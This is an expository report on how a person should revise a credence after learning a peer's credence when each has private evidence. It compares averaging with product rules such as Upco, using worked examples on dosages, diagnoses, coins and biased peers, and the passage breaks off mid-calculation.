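# How to update on a peer's credence when each of you has private evidence

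## Two credences and the evidence behind them

When two people assign different probabilities to the same claim, each can treat the other's number as evidence. Philosophers and statisticians study how much, and in which direction, each should then revise their own. The answer depends on whether they have the same evidence. If both have seen the same facts, they differ only in how they interpret them. More often, each has seen something the other has not, and then the right credence for both can be higher or lower than both of their numbers.

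The philosopher David Christensen, in *Disagreement as Evidence* (2009), describes a doctor who calculates the dosage of a drug. The doctor is inclined to be very sure of the answer but, knowing that anyone can make a calculation error, settles on 97% confidence. The doctor then asks an equally qualified colleague for an independent opinion. The colleague arrives at the same dosage and is 96% confident in it, presumably after a similar allowance for error.

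An obvious procedure is to average the two figures, which gives 96.5%. This lowers the doctor's confidence and raises the probability of a wrong dosage from 3% to 3.5%, even though the second opinion was that the dosage is right. Christensen thinks the doctor should become more confident, and gives a parallel case, with 92% and 91%, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), learning that one's peers agree should probably raise one's confidence, provided that they were more confident than oneself. The colleague was slightly less confident than the doctor, so under that condition the doctor has no reason to become more confident.

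### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The doctor's credence in the dosage is 0.97. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core norms. The first is that credences should obey the laws of probability, so that a person's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. The second, called conditionalization, is that when people get new evidence, they should give up every possibility it rules out and rescale their credences in the rest in proportion. A person's credence before getting the evidence is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. Bayesians disagree about where priors should come from. Some permit any prior that obeys those laws, while others add requirements, such as spreading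 credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Two people's credences may therefore differ because of their priors rather than their evidence.

Odds make the arithmetic easier. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a credence of 0.5 is odds of 1, a credence of 0.8 is odds of 4, and the two doctors' credences are odds of about 32 and exactly 24. To get back from odds to a credence, divide the odds by one plus the odds. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

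posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves your credence unchanged.

*Bayes' rule*, a guide on the website LessWrong, gives the example of an HIV test that comes back positive for 99.7% of infected people and 0.2% of uninfected people. A positive result is therefore about 500 times as probable if the patient is infected. If the odds of infection before the test are 1 to 100,000, a positive result raises them to 500 to 100,000, or 1 to 200, which is a credence of about 0.005. Although the result is very strong evidence of infection, the patient is still almost certainly uninfected.

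Working in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, turns the multiplication into addition. In base 10, the patient starts at −5, the test adds 2.7, and the result is −2.3. Zero on this scale is a credence of one half. A given piece of evidence always moves a person the same distance in log-odds, but the change in probability also depends on the starting point. A likelihood ratio of 2 takes a credence of 0.1 to about 0.18, and a credence of 0.5 to about 0.67. Near 0 and 1, large changes in the odds look small when written as probabilities. Moving from 0.97 to 0.99, for example, roughly triples the odds, from about 32 to 99.

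A colleague's credence is one more piece of evidence, so the same rule covers it. Suppose that one person has credence *p* in a claim A and learns that another has credence *q*. Bayes' rule, as Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, apply it to this case, gives the first person's new odds as

*p* / (1 − *p*) × Pr(the other reports *q*, if A is true) / Pr(the other reports *q*, if A is false)

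Both probabilities on the right are the first person's own, and *q* affects the update only through them. The doctor has to judge how much more probable a report of 0.96 would be if the dosage were right than if it were wrong. That depends on how the colleague works and on what they have both relied on.

### Private signals, shared evidence and peers

Shared evidence is evidence that both parties have already used in reaching their credences, and a private signal is evidence that only one of them has. Eder, in *Disagreement in a Group*, quotes an example of Richard Feldman's that shows the difference. Two detectives are investigating a crime. One has evidence that incriminates a suspect called Lefty, and the other has evidence that incriminates a suspect called Righty. Until he hears about the other's evidence, each detective justifiably believes that his own suspect is guilty. Whatever both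 detectives know about the crime is shared evidence, and the evidence each has against his own suspect is a private signal.

Eder notes that recent writing on disagreement has concentrated on people who have no private signals. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two friends who ask whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s, and whose only evidence is the same set of statistics and sociological reports. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, supposes that neither party has any relevant consideration that the other lacks, and gives the examples of jurors at the same trial and forecasters with the same meteorological data. The purpose of stipulating shared evidence is to isolate the question of what to do when someone equally able reads the same evidence differently.

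The assumption that peers share the same evidence is seldom true of actual people. Cohen adopts it in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* but concedes that no two people ever have exactly the same evidence. Cohen thinks they often share enough that neither has an advantage. Easwaran and colleagues doubt that the assumption is even clear. They describe two chicken-sexers, who have learned to tell male chicks from female by looking at a great many of each but cannot explain how they do it. Both look at the same chick, and one has credence 0.7 that it is male while the other has 0.9. They have the same sensory information, but each may be responding to a different cue, and it may make no sense to separate the evidence behind either credence from the response to it.

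The two doctors are in a similar position. They may well have read the same chart, but each has done a calculation that the other lacks. The result of a competent calculation is evidence about the right dosage, much as a thermometer's reading is evidence about the temperature. If private signals include such results, people who have studied the same documents can still learn a good deal from each other's credences. We therefore have to drop the assumption of equal evidence.

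Cohen argues that when two people have the same evidence, a difference in their credences points to another way of reasoning from it. If their evidence differs, the difference in credence points instead to evidence that one of them lacks. Cohen imagines a reliable third party who knows what each of two people has seen and certifies that both have responded rationally to it. Neither needs to suspect an error of reasoning, yet each should still revise, because the other's credence reflects evidence they lack.

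"Peer" needs a definition that fits people with private evidence. Many philosophers reserve the word for people who are equals in their familiarity with the evidence and in intelligence, care and freedom from bias. Elga counts a friend as a peer about a claim if, supposing the two of them will disagree about it, both are equally likely to be mistaken. This condition is demanding. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on disagreement, someone can think that Taylor is exactly as likely as anyone else to judge correctly whether global warming is happening, and still be 95% sure that if Taylor denied it, Taylor would be the one in error.

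Easwaran and colleagues define a peer less strictly, as someone who you think has formed a view reasonably, using evidence and reasoning that probably differ from your own. Peers in this sense may know different amounts, and they need not disagree. "Peer" has this meaning in the rest of the report.

### Averaging and the equal weight view

Applying Bayes' rule in full requires a great deal of information. With two claims, each true or false, and one peer whose credences come in multiples of 0.25, Easwaran and colleagues count 140 combinations of facts and opinions that a person needs credences for. With two peers whose credences come in multiples of 0.1, there are more than 300,000. Someone who has just met a professor from a distant university can also hardly have had prior expectations about that professor's credences.

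Averaging does without all this. If two people have credences *p* and *q*, each moves to

(*p* + *q*) / 2

Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, call this rule straight averaging. In Kelly's example, an atheist who gives the existence of God a credence of 0.1 and an agnostic who gives it 0.5 both end up at 0.3. A more general version, linear pooling, allows unequal weights: *w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × *q*, with *w* between 0 and 1. The closer a person sets *w* to 1, the less they defer to the other. The rule extends to any number of people if the weights add up to 1.

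Its other attraction is that, with equal weights, it treats both parties alike. Cohen argues that the mere fact that an opinion is mine cannot make it rational, just as the mere fact that an action is mine cannot make it right. Kelly, who ultimately rejects the equal weight view, offers two cases that make it seem almost trivially true. In one, two equally sharp-sighted people stand at the finishing line of a close race and see different horses win. In the other, two people's equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees. It would be odd for either person to favor what they saw, or their thermometer's reading, just because it was theirs.

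Elga argues from track records that, without some prior reason to favor one judge, two people who disagree should each think both equally likely to be right. Suppose two friends judge a long series of races without ever learning the results, and after each disagreement one of them may reasonably be 70% confident of having been right. After enough races, that friend would be nearly certain of being the better judge, which Elga finds absurd because the only evidence would be that the two had often disagreed.

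This is the equal weight view, on which a person should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. Cohen and Kelly both read it as an instruction to average the two credences. But the arguments for it concern people who have come to opposite conclusions, and they show only that neither person may favor their own opinion. They don't settle what credences two people should adopt when, like the doctors, both lean toward the same conclusion.

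On Elga's equal weight view, a person who learns that an advisor disagrees should assign the same probability to being right as they would have assigned beforehand to being right in a disagreement of that kind, with their reasoning about the disputed question set aside. Elga remarks that the view does not in general call for averaging two people's probabilities, and Christensen holds that the doctor can become more confident while giving the colleague's opinion equal weight. Easwaran and colleagues take the essence of the view to be symmetry, meaning that the result should depend on the two credences and not on whose they are. If the doctor had said 0.96 and the colleague 0.97, the answer would have to be the same. Averaging meets this condition, as do other rules, including one that multiplies odds.

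Kelly's thermometers may also make averaging look better than it is. Temperature is a quantity, so when one thermometer reads a little high and the other a little low, the mean can be a good estimate of it. The dosage, however, is either right or wrong, and the credences of 0.97 and 0.96 each reflect how strongly one doctor's evidence supports the dosage. They are not two readings of a true probability that must lie near both.

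### Updating, group opinion and testimony

The doctor wants to know what one person should believe after hearing another's credence. Easwaran and colleagues call this the problem of updating, and it is the subject here. It is easy to confuse with the problem of aggregation, which is to find a single probability to represent the opinion of a group. Stone proposed weighted averaging in 1961 as a way to aggregate opinions, and later writers adapted it to updating.

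A board deciding on an investment may need a joint figure, but adopting one does not require any member to change their mind. Eder, for instance, looks for a compromise that the members of a group can act on while each keeps their own credence. The mean of their credences might be a fair compromise even if it is the wrong credence for every member to hold. Writers on aggregation also commonly suppose that the members have already explained their reasons to one another and revised their credences until nobody wants to revise further. Updating on a peer's credence happens before that point and is part of how the group reaches it.

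Another problem is how to weigh testimony, where witnesses simply affirm or deny a claim and its probability has to be worked out from their number and reliability. The mathematics is old (Condorcet's jury theorem dates from 1785), and some of it carries over to credences, but a person's confidence is not a measure of their reliability. A colleague who is 96% confident of a dosage may not be right about dosages 96% of the time. A doctor who hears "96%" learns more than she would from a plain "yes", but she still needs to know how often the colleague would be that confident of a wrong dosage.

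## Combining two independent signals

### Conditioning on a report

Statisticians developed the Bayesian approach, in which the doctor conditions on the colleague's 96%, for decision-makers who consult experts. Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, considered a decision-maker who knows little about a quantity and has to combine several experts' probability distributions over its possible values. Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, proved that a decision-maker who consults a single calibrated expert should multiply the expert's probabilities by their own prior probabilities. An expert is calibrated, roughly, if their 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derived a similar product formula for conditionally independent experts who each give a probability that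 an event will happen.

The likelihoods are hard to estimate. Even after years of working together, the doctor is unlikely to have seen enough reports of 0.96 to estimate how probable one would be if the dosage were right or if it were wrong. Also, if a credence can be any number between 0 and 1, the probability of any exact value is zero, and Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero. Easwaran and colleagues avoid this by comparing probability densities, which amounts to asking how probable a report very close to 0.96 would be.

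But the update uses only the ratio of the two probabilities. A person who cannot estimate either probability can sometimes work out the ratio from the peer's credence.

### The product rule

Suppose that you and a peer start with the same credence in a claim A. You then see a private signal E, the peer sees a private signal F, and each of you conditions on what you saw. By Bayes' rule,

your odds = prior odds × Pr(E, if A is true) / Pr(E, if A is false)

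peer's odds = prior odds × Pr(F, if A is true) / Pr(F, if A is false)

You would like to have the odds of someone who has seen both signals. That person would multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of E and F together. If the signals are conditionally independent, then

Pr(E and F, if A is true) = Pr(E, if A is true) × Pr(F, if A is true)

and the same holds if A is false. The likelihood ratio of the pair is therefore the product of the two separate ratios:

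new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of E × likelihood ratio of F

The prior odds times the likelihood ratio of E are simply your current odds. You have not seen F, but you can recover its likelihood ratio by dividing the peer's odds by the prior odds. Substituting this gives the product rule:

new odds = your odds × peer's odds ÷ prior odds

In log-odds, you add the two reports and subtract the prior:

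new log-odds = your log-odds + peer's log-odds − prior log-odds

You don't need to know what the peer's signal F was. Many signals could have led the peer to the same credence, but given a common prior, they must all have the same likelihood ratio, so each would have the same effect on your credence in A. But you have to believe that the peer responded correctly to the signal and that, whichever signal it was, it was conditionally independent of yours. For each further peer, you multiply by that peer's odds and divide by the prior odds once more.

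We divide by the prior odds because both reports already include the prior. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes a patient, Jane, whose two doctors run different diagnostic tests for a disease that affects 15% of the population. One doctor gives a 70% probability that she has it, and the other gives 60%. Their odds are 7/3 and 3/2, which multiply to 3.5. Dividing by the prior odds of 3/17 gives about 19.8, or a credence of 95%. Without the division, Jane would get 78%, because she would be counting the rarity of the disease twice.

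This method assumes that the doctors took the base rate into account, and people often don't. If a test that is 80% accurate comes back positive for this disease, the patient has a 41% chance of having it, but Kong and colleagues note that most people given a problem of this kind answer 80%. If both of Jane's doctors had ignored the base rate, their odds would be likelihood ratios, and Jane should multiply the product of their odds, 3.5, by the prior odds, 3/17, instead of dividing. That gives 38%. If each doctor had given the base rate exactly half its proper weight in log-odds, multiplying their odds would count it once, and Jane would not need to know it. Kong and colleagues find that someone who doesn't know the base rate can combine forecasts like these almost perfectly, but has no method that does as well in the worst case when the forecasters are perfect Bayesians.

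### Where the answer lies

The new credence may be higher than both reports, lower than both, or between them, depending on where the prior is. To see why, write the product rule in two ways:

new odds = your odds × (peer's odds ÷ prior odds)

new odds = peer's odds × (your odds ÷ prior odds)

Odds rise with credence, so each bracket is greater than 1 if the credence in it is above the prior and less than 1 if it is below. If both credences are above the prior, the new odds are therefore higher than either person's, and if both are below it, the new odds are lower than either person's. If one credence is above the prior and the other is below it, the new odds are between the two people's odds. If one of you is still at the prior, that person's bracket equals 1 and the combined credence is the other person's credence.

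The same two reports can therefore justify very different updates. Suppose you give a claim a 20% probability and a peer gives it 30%. Your odds are 1/4 and the peer's are 3/7, and their product is 3/28.

| Common prior | Likelihood ratio of your signal | Likelihood ratio of the peer's signal | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 | 3.86 | 49% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.29 | 24% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.43 | 10% |

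If the prior is 10%, each of you has found evidence for the claim. Neither signal alone makes the claim probable, but together they raise its probability to almost 50%. If the prior is 50%, each of you has found evidence against the claim, and it is less probable than either of you thought. If the prior is 25%, your signals point in opposite directions and nearly cancel. Averaging gives 25% in every row. For these two reports, it matches the product rule only if the prior is about 24.3%.

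In the dosage case, the doctors' odds are 97/3 and 24. With a prior of one half, the prior odds are 1 and the new odds are 776, a credence of about 99.9%. The probability of a wrong dosage falls from 3% to about 0.13%. Although the colleague was slightly less confident than the doctor, the colleague's credence raises the doctor's because it is above the prior. Even a colleague who was 60% confident would have raised the doctor's credence from 97% to 98%.

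One half is a high prior for a particular dosage, since there were presumably many candidates before anyone did the calculation. A prior of 10% would raise the answer from 99.9% to 99.99%. Independence is a bigger worry, because if both doctors copied the patient's weight from the same faulty chart, they could agree on the same wrong dosage, and 99.9% would be far too high. For some kinds of claim, the rule overshoots even when the signals are independent.

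You can be more certain of the direction in which your credence should change than of the size of the change. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of two people who watch a race and, before speaking to each other, each have credence 0.8 that a certain horse won. If you think your peer is more likely to report 0.8 when that horse has won than when it has lost, the report is evidence that it won, and conditioning on it must raise your credence, even if you don't know how much more likely the report is.

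### Upco

Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule for people who have no likelihoods to work with. They call it Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". If your credence is *p* and your peer's is *q*, both of you move to

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

To apply Upco, you multiply your odds by the peer's. This is the product rule with a prior of one half, because the prior odds are then 1 and dividing by them changes nothing. George Boole published the formula in 1857, in an article on testimony, long before it was called Upco.

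Two friends who each have credence 0.6 that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay, rather than of Paraguay, both move to 0.69. If one has 0.4 and the other 0.9, both move to 0.86. A peer with credence 0.5 doesn't change yours. Credences of 0.3 and 0.7 combine to 0.5, which is also their average. Easwaran and colleagues suspect that such cases have misled philosophers, who mostly discuss peers with equal confidence on opposite sides. Any rule that treats the two people alike, and treats the claim and its negation alike, must give 0.5 in such a case, so the example can't support averaging over other such rules.

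Upco gives the same result as conditioning if you have particular expectations about what your peer will report. Suppose that the peer rounds every credence to the nearest tenth. If A is true, you think a report of 0 has probability 0, a report of 0.1 has probability 1/55, and so on up to 10/55 for a report of 1. If A is false, you have the same probabilities in reverse order. A report of 0.8 then has probability 8/55 if A is true and 2/55 if it is false. The ratio is 4, which equals the odds for a credence of 0.8. Without the rounding, a report of *q* has density 2*q* if A is true and 2(1 − *q*) if it is false. Both densities are straight lines, so they are called linear likelihoods.

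Upco agrees with conditioning as long as a report of *q* is *q*/(1 − *q*) times as probable if A is true as it is if A is false. In other words, someone who started at one half and heard only this report should end up at *q*. You can multiply both densities by the same positive function of *q*, and rescale them by the same constant, without changing their ratio. So the condition can still hold if, for instance, you expect a cautious peer who nearly always reports something close to 0.5.

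The effect can be much larger with more people. Easwaran and colleagues compare Upco with Condorcet's jury theorem by treating each juror's vote as a credence equal to the juror's reliability. If ten independent jurors, each 80% reliable, all vote the same way, the odds that they are right are 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one. A vote of 1,010 to 1,000 among equally reliable jurors gives the same odds, because opposing votes cancel. This follows from the jurors' independence, though many people find it hard to believe. Averaging the credences gives 0.8 for the ten jurors and just over 0.5 for the 2,010.

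Upco's built-in prior of one half can also cause trouble. Suppose you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, so your credence in April 8 is 1/365. Alice tells you that it is either April 8 or April 9, and has credence 0.5 in each. If you apply Upco to "April 8" and its negation, Alice's 0.5 counts as no evidence and you stay at 1/365. Easwaran and colleagues avoid this by applying the rule to all 365 days at once. You multiply the two credences in each day and rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.5 for April 8. The product rule also gives 0.5, and more directly, because your credence is still at the prior of 1/365 and so you adopt Alice's.

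Easwaran and colleagues also offer a version of Upco with an adjustable "break-even point", the credence at which a peer's report gives you no evidence either way. In standard Upco, this point is one half. If you set it to the common prior instead, you get the product rule.

### Recovering a peer's evidence

In *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, Pettigrew and Weisberg ask when multiplying credences gives you exactly what you would have believed if you had seen the peer's evidence yourself. In their main example, you and a friend both start out treating every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 as equally probable. You each toss the coin 20 times in private. You get 5 heads and your friend gets 15.

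Your credences now form a curve that peaks at a bias of 0.25, and your friend's form one that peaks at 0.75. If you multiply the curves point by point and rescale, you get exactly the curve that someone who had seen all 40 tosses, 20 of them heads, would have. It has a single peak at 0.5, whereas the average of your two curves has two humps with a dip in the middle. Multiplying also works if one of you has tossed the coin 10 times and the other 20. More tosses produce a narrower curve, so multiplying automatically gives more influence to the person with more evidence.

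The theorems about Upco assume that your evidence is independent of the peer's given each hypothesis, and that you and the peer agree about how probable each hypothesis makes the peer's evidence. If the peer's prior was uniform, meaning that it gave every hypothesis the same probability, using Upco is equivalent to conditioning on the peer's evidence. If the prior was not uniform but you know what it was, you can correct for it by multiplying your credence in each hypothesis by the peer's, dividing by the peer's prior credence in that hypothesis, and rescaling so that the total is 1.

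A posterior is a prior multiplied by a likelihood and then rescaled, so dividing the peer's posterior by the peer's prior leaves only the likelihood of the peer's evidence. Multiplying your own credences by that likelihood and rescaling gives the same result as conditioning on the evidence yourself.

The divisor in this theorem is the peer's prior, not yours. If you share a prior, the two are the same, and for a claim and its negation the result is the product rule. So, strictly speaking, you need to know the peer's prior, but you don't need to share it. The problem is harder if you don't know it. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, credit Dietrich with showing in 2010 that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own.

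Pettigrew and Weisberg think the independence assumption is reasonable for hypotheses that specify the chances of the data. If you suppose that a coin has a particular bias, you can't learn anything about one person's tosses from another's. They say the same of a fully specified climate model and the temperatures that two teams measure in different years. Most claims that people argue about are much vaguer. "The project will fail" doesn't specify the chance of anything that either party has observed, so independence needs a separate argument.

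### Averaging and the order of events

If two independent signals point the same way from the prior, the right credence is outside the range between the reports, so averaging cannot reach it. The result of averaging also depends on when you learn each peer's credence. Suppose your credence is 0.3 and you will meet two peers, with credences of 0.5 and 0.8. If you meet the peer at 0.5 first, you average to 0.4 and then to 0.6. If you meet the peer at 0.8 first, you average to 0.55 and then to 0.525. If you meet both together, you average to 0.533. Upco gives 0.63 in every case.

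Cohen replies that you should keep a running average over all the peers you have met, which gives 0.533 regardless of the order. Easwaran and colleagues object that you would then have to remember, for every claim, how many people had contributed to your credence. This objection is not decisive, because it's easy to keep count of two or three peers, and anyone who uses the product rule also has to remember the prior. But a running average still can't fall outside the range of the reports.

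A more serious problem is that averaging does not commute with conditioning, so the result depends on whether you average before or after you learn something else. Easwaran and colleagues imagine that two coins are about to be tossed. You think that each has a one-third chance of landing heads, your peer thinks two-thirds, and you agree that the tosses are independent. Suppose you first see the first coin land heads. Your credence in heads on the second is still 1/3, and averaging with your peer moves it to 1/2. If you instead average first, over the four possible outcomes, you get 5/18 each for two heads and two tails, and 4/18 for each mixed outcome. When you then see the first coin land heads, your credence in heads on the second becomes 5/9. Averaging first has made you treat one toss as evidence about the other, although you and your peer both thought they were independent. With Upco,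 each of the four outcomes gets 1/4, and you end up at 1/2 in either order.

Wagner, who has defended averaging, says that in a similar case you should obviously average the chances of heads first and then calculate the probabilities of the outcomes, treating them as independent events. Easwaran and colleagues agree that this is sometimes right, but they don't see what in the averaging rule would lead anyone to do it.

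You could instead defend the figure of 5/9, which is correct if you think it equally likely that you or your peer is right about both coins. Heads on the first toss then favors your peer, because it is twice as probable on your peer's view as on yours. After seeing heads, you should therefore give your peer twice as much weight, and if you do, you get 5/9 in the other order as well. The mistake is to give equal weights regardless of what has happened.

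Weber (2021), in *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition*, argues that the order in which peers acquire evidence should sometimes matter. Two detectives, Richard and Siena, are wondering whether the butler committed a murder and whether the gardener saw him in the billiard room just beforehand. Each has credence 1/4 that both are true. Richard has credence 1/2 that the gardener saw the butler there, and Siena has 1/3. If they learn that the gardener did see him and then average their credences, they both reach 5/8 that the butler is guilty, but they reach 3/5 if they average first.

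According to Weber, disagreement with a peer is unlike ordinary evidence because it casts doubt on how you assessed the evidence you already had. You should therefore usually take in new evidence before exchanging views, so that the exchange tests your assessment of all of it. However, Weber concludes that we should give up both splitting the difference and strict conditioning. The argument also depends on the two people having assessed the same evidence, which peers with private signals have not done.

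### Deferring to two experts

*Coherent combination of experts' opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) defines an expert as someone who shares your view of the world but knows more than you do, so that you would adopt her opinion if you learned it. Suppose two weather forecasters, Al and Bert, are both experts in this sense. You plan to adopt either forecaster's probability of rain if you hear only that one, and to take the average if you hear both and they differ. Dawid and colleagues proved that these plans are consistent only if you are certain that the two forecasts will be the same. *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* (Gallow, 2018) gives a version of the result for two forecasters.

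To see why, suppose the highest forecast that either of them might give when they disagree is 80%, and that Al is the one who might give it. When Al says 80%, Bert must say 80% or less. If Bert also says 80%, your credence stays at 80%, and if he says less, averaging takes it below 80%. Your credence after hearing only Al has to be the mean of the credences you would have after also hearing Bert, weighted by the probability of each of his forecasts. So it must be below 80%, but if you defer to Al, it is exactly 80%.

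This argument relies only on the fact that the average of two different forecasts lies strictly between them, so other kinds of mean fail in the same way. Pettigrew and Weisberg credit Snow Zhang with the general result for a finite number of possibilities. Wroński and Gyenis (2024) give another proof of it in *How to serve two epistemic masters*. In statistics, *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* similarly reports that if forecasters use their information accurately, a combined forecast that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts is never efficient in practice.

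The product rule avoids the contradiction because it can take you above 80%. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, three people share their information and agree on a credence of 0.7. One stays home while the other two look for more evidence separately, and both return with a credence of 0.8. The one who stayed home would adopt 0.8 after hearing from only one of them, but should move to 0.87 after hearing from both. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that if two experts share your prior and their evidence is conditionally independent, you can always combine their credences this way while deferring to each expert separately.

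Wroński and Gyenis point out that Upco can't always do this. Suppose that Al only says 70% or 80%, and Bert only says 60% or 90%. When Al says 80%, Upco gives you a credence above 80% whatever Bert says, so you cannot be deferring to Al. Someone who averages can defer to Al here, but not to both Al and Bert. But the difficulty comes from Upco's prior of one half. Your prior has to equal the mean of the forecasts you expect from an expert, and all of these forecasts are above one half.

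Suppose instead that the prior is 75% and the forecasters' evidence is conditionally independent. When Al says 80%, the product rule gives 67% if Bert says 60%, and 92% if Bert says 90%. Given Al's forecast, the probabilities of Bert's two forecasts are 48% and 52%, so the weighted mean of your credences is exactly 80%, as deferring to Al requires.

### What can be said for averaging

If you average two experts' forecasts, you can drop the requirement to defer completely to both. In one of Wroński and Gyenis's examples, Al says 20% or 80%, Bert says 40% or 60%, and you give Al a weight of 0.4 and Bert 0.6. You can then defer fully to Bert and come within about 13 percentage points of deferring to Al. In another example, the experts' forecasts are close together and differ only 4% of the time, and there you can defer fully to one expert and come within 0.2 points of deferring to the other.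 So averaging does little harm when experts almost always agree, but more harm when each has a lot of private evidence, which is when you have the most to learn from hearing both.

Genest and Schervish offer better support for averaging. They show that a weighted average of your credence and the experts' can follow from Bayes' theorem if you specify only the mean of the credences you expect the experts to report and require your updating formula to meet a certain consistency condition. But if you also accept that the experts are conditionally independent, you have specified more than the mean, and in the same article they derive a product formula for that case.

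McConway and Wagner also proved independently in the early 1980s that, when there are more than two possibilities, only weighted averages make your new credence in a claim depend only on the two people's credences in that claim. Easwaran and colleagues think a good rule should lack this property. Suppose you and a peer watch a race between horses A, B and C. If you both have credence 1/3 in each horse, neither of you should change your mind. Now suppose you each have strong, independent evidence that B beat C, so you both give A 1/3, B almost 2/3 and C almost nothing. Together you have better evidence for B than either had alone, so B's probability should go up. C's is already near zero, so A's must go down. Upco takes A to about 0.2 and B to about 0.8. A's probability should therefore fall in the second case but not the first, even though you both gave A 1/3 in each.

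Lehrer and Wagner think it obvious that if everyone has the same credence in a claim, the combined credence should be the same. This is reasonable if the aim is to represent a group's opinion. As a rule for updating, it would mean that a peer who agrees with you exactly can never give you any evidence, no matter how different your grounds for agreeing are.

Averaging has another use when the evidence is not independent. In *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools*, DeGroot and Mortera (1991) consider people who share a prior but have each seen different data. They work out the best way to combine these people's opinions when the data are conditionally independent. When the data are not, multiplying the likelihood ratios is no longer correct, and for some such problems they calculate the best weights for an average instead.

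## Adjusting for the peer and for the kind of claim

The product rule uses the common prior as the break-even point, which assumes that the peer has responded correctly to the evidence. If the peer is biased, overconfident or underconfident, you have to correct their report before applying the rule. Claims about chance events raise another difficulty, because people's evidence often bears on the chance and only indirectly on the event.

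### Biased peers

Easwaran and colleagues imagine two fans of the Los Angeles Clippers, a basketball team, wondering whether the team will win tonight. Suppose you are one of them, and you know your friend is an optimist who gives the team a 60% chance when there is no particular reason to expect either result. You should then treat a report of 60% as no evidence, so you divide your friend's reported odds by 1.5, the odds for 60%, instead of by the prior odds.

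If your credence is 50%, a report of 60% leaves it unchanged. A report of 80% raises it to 73%, whereas Upco would raise it to 80%. A report of 50% lowers it to 40%, because an optimist who expects an even game has probably seen something discouraging. The correction has the same effect as consulting an imaginary third fan whose credence is 40%.

The break-even point depends on both the baseline and the bias. If the Clippers were 70% favorites before either of you learned anything, and optimism multiplies your friend's odds by 1.5, the break-even odds are 7/3 × 1.5 = 3.5, a credence of 78%. This assumes that the bias always multiplies the odds by the same factor. If your friend is optimistic only about important games, you need a separate break-even point for those.

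### Peers of unequal skill

In an average, you can give a better judge a larger weight. The equivalent for a rule that multiplies odds is an exponent:

new odds = your odds × (peer's odds)^*w*

Your own weight has to be 1, or else hearing your own opinion repeated would change it. A weight of 2 treats one report as if two independent peers had made it. If you start at 50% and a peer with a weight of 2 reports 80%, the weight squares the peer's odds from 4 to 16, and you move to 94%. Oddly, you end up far more confident than the peer, even though you trust their judgment more than your own. Easwaran and colleagues point this out and leave open whether another system of weights could avoid it.

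An exponent corrects for a peer's confidence, which is different from skill. An exponent of 2 is right for someone who habitually underrates their own evidence. A well-informed, calibrated peer should get an exponent of 1, because good evidence already moves their credences further from the baseline. Exponents below 1 suit overconfident peers. With an exponent of one half, a report of 80% takes you from 50% to only 67%. If the baseline isn't 50%, the exponent should apply to the peer's odds divided by the baseline odds, since that ratio is what the peer's evidence contributed.

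Some peers have no more evidence than you but are better at interpreting it. Pettigrew and Weisberg suggest treating their skill as if it were extra evidence. Someone who has handled many coins may suspect that a new one is fair and reason as though they had already seen it land heads in five of ten tosses. If you trust that suspicion, you should not divide it out along with the peer's prior. Multiplying your credences by the peer's, without the division, adds the imaginary tosses to your own evidence.

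Some people's confidence in a claim counts as evidence against it. Easwaran and colleagues call them anti-experts and suggest that most of us know political pundits and movie critics like this. To update on an anti-expert, you use their credence in the opposite claim, which is the same as giving them a weight of −1. If such a critic is 80% confident that you will like a movie, your credence falls from 50% to 20%. A critic who is merely unreliable should have a weight of 0. An anti-expert has to be wrong so regularly that believing the opposite would make you more accurate.

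### Dice and coins

Suppose two people each assign a probability of 1/6 to a fair die landing on six. Both have odds of 1/5, so Upco gives odds of 1/25, which would lower each person's credence to under 4%. But both should keep their credence at 1/6, because neither has learned anything about the throw.

This is a good objection to using a baseline of one half for a die, but not to multiplying odds. The baseline is 1/6, and both people's credences still equal it. The product rule multiplies their odds to get 1/25, then divides by the baseline odds of 1/5. The result is odds of 1/5, which is a credence of 1/6. Upco also gives the right answer if you apply it to all six faces at once, because multiplying by a uniform set of credences and renormalizing changes nothing. Averaging gives 1/6 too, but it would do so even if both people had started at one half and each reached 1/6 through independent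 evidence against a six.

Easwaran and colleagues give a harder case. An urn contains fair coins and coins biased two to one in favor of heads. You and a peer draw a coin, which someone will toss tomorrow. Each of you has independent evidence about which kind it is, and each has a credence of 60% that it will land heads. Upco gives 69%, but even if you were certain that the coin was biased, your credence in heads should be only 67%.

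The solution is to work out what each of you thinks about the coin. Someone with credence *b* that it is biased should give heads a probability of

1/2 × (1 − *b*) + 2/3 × *b* = 1/2 + *b*/6

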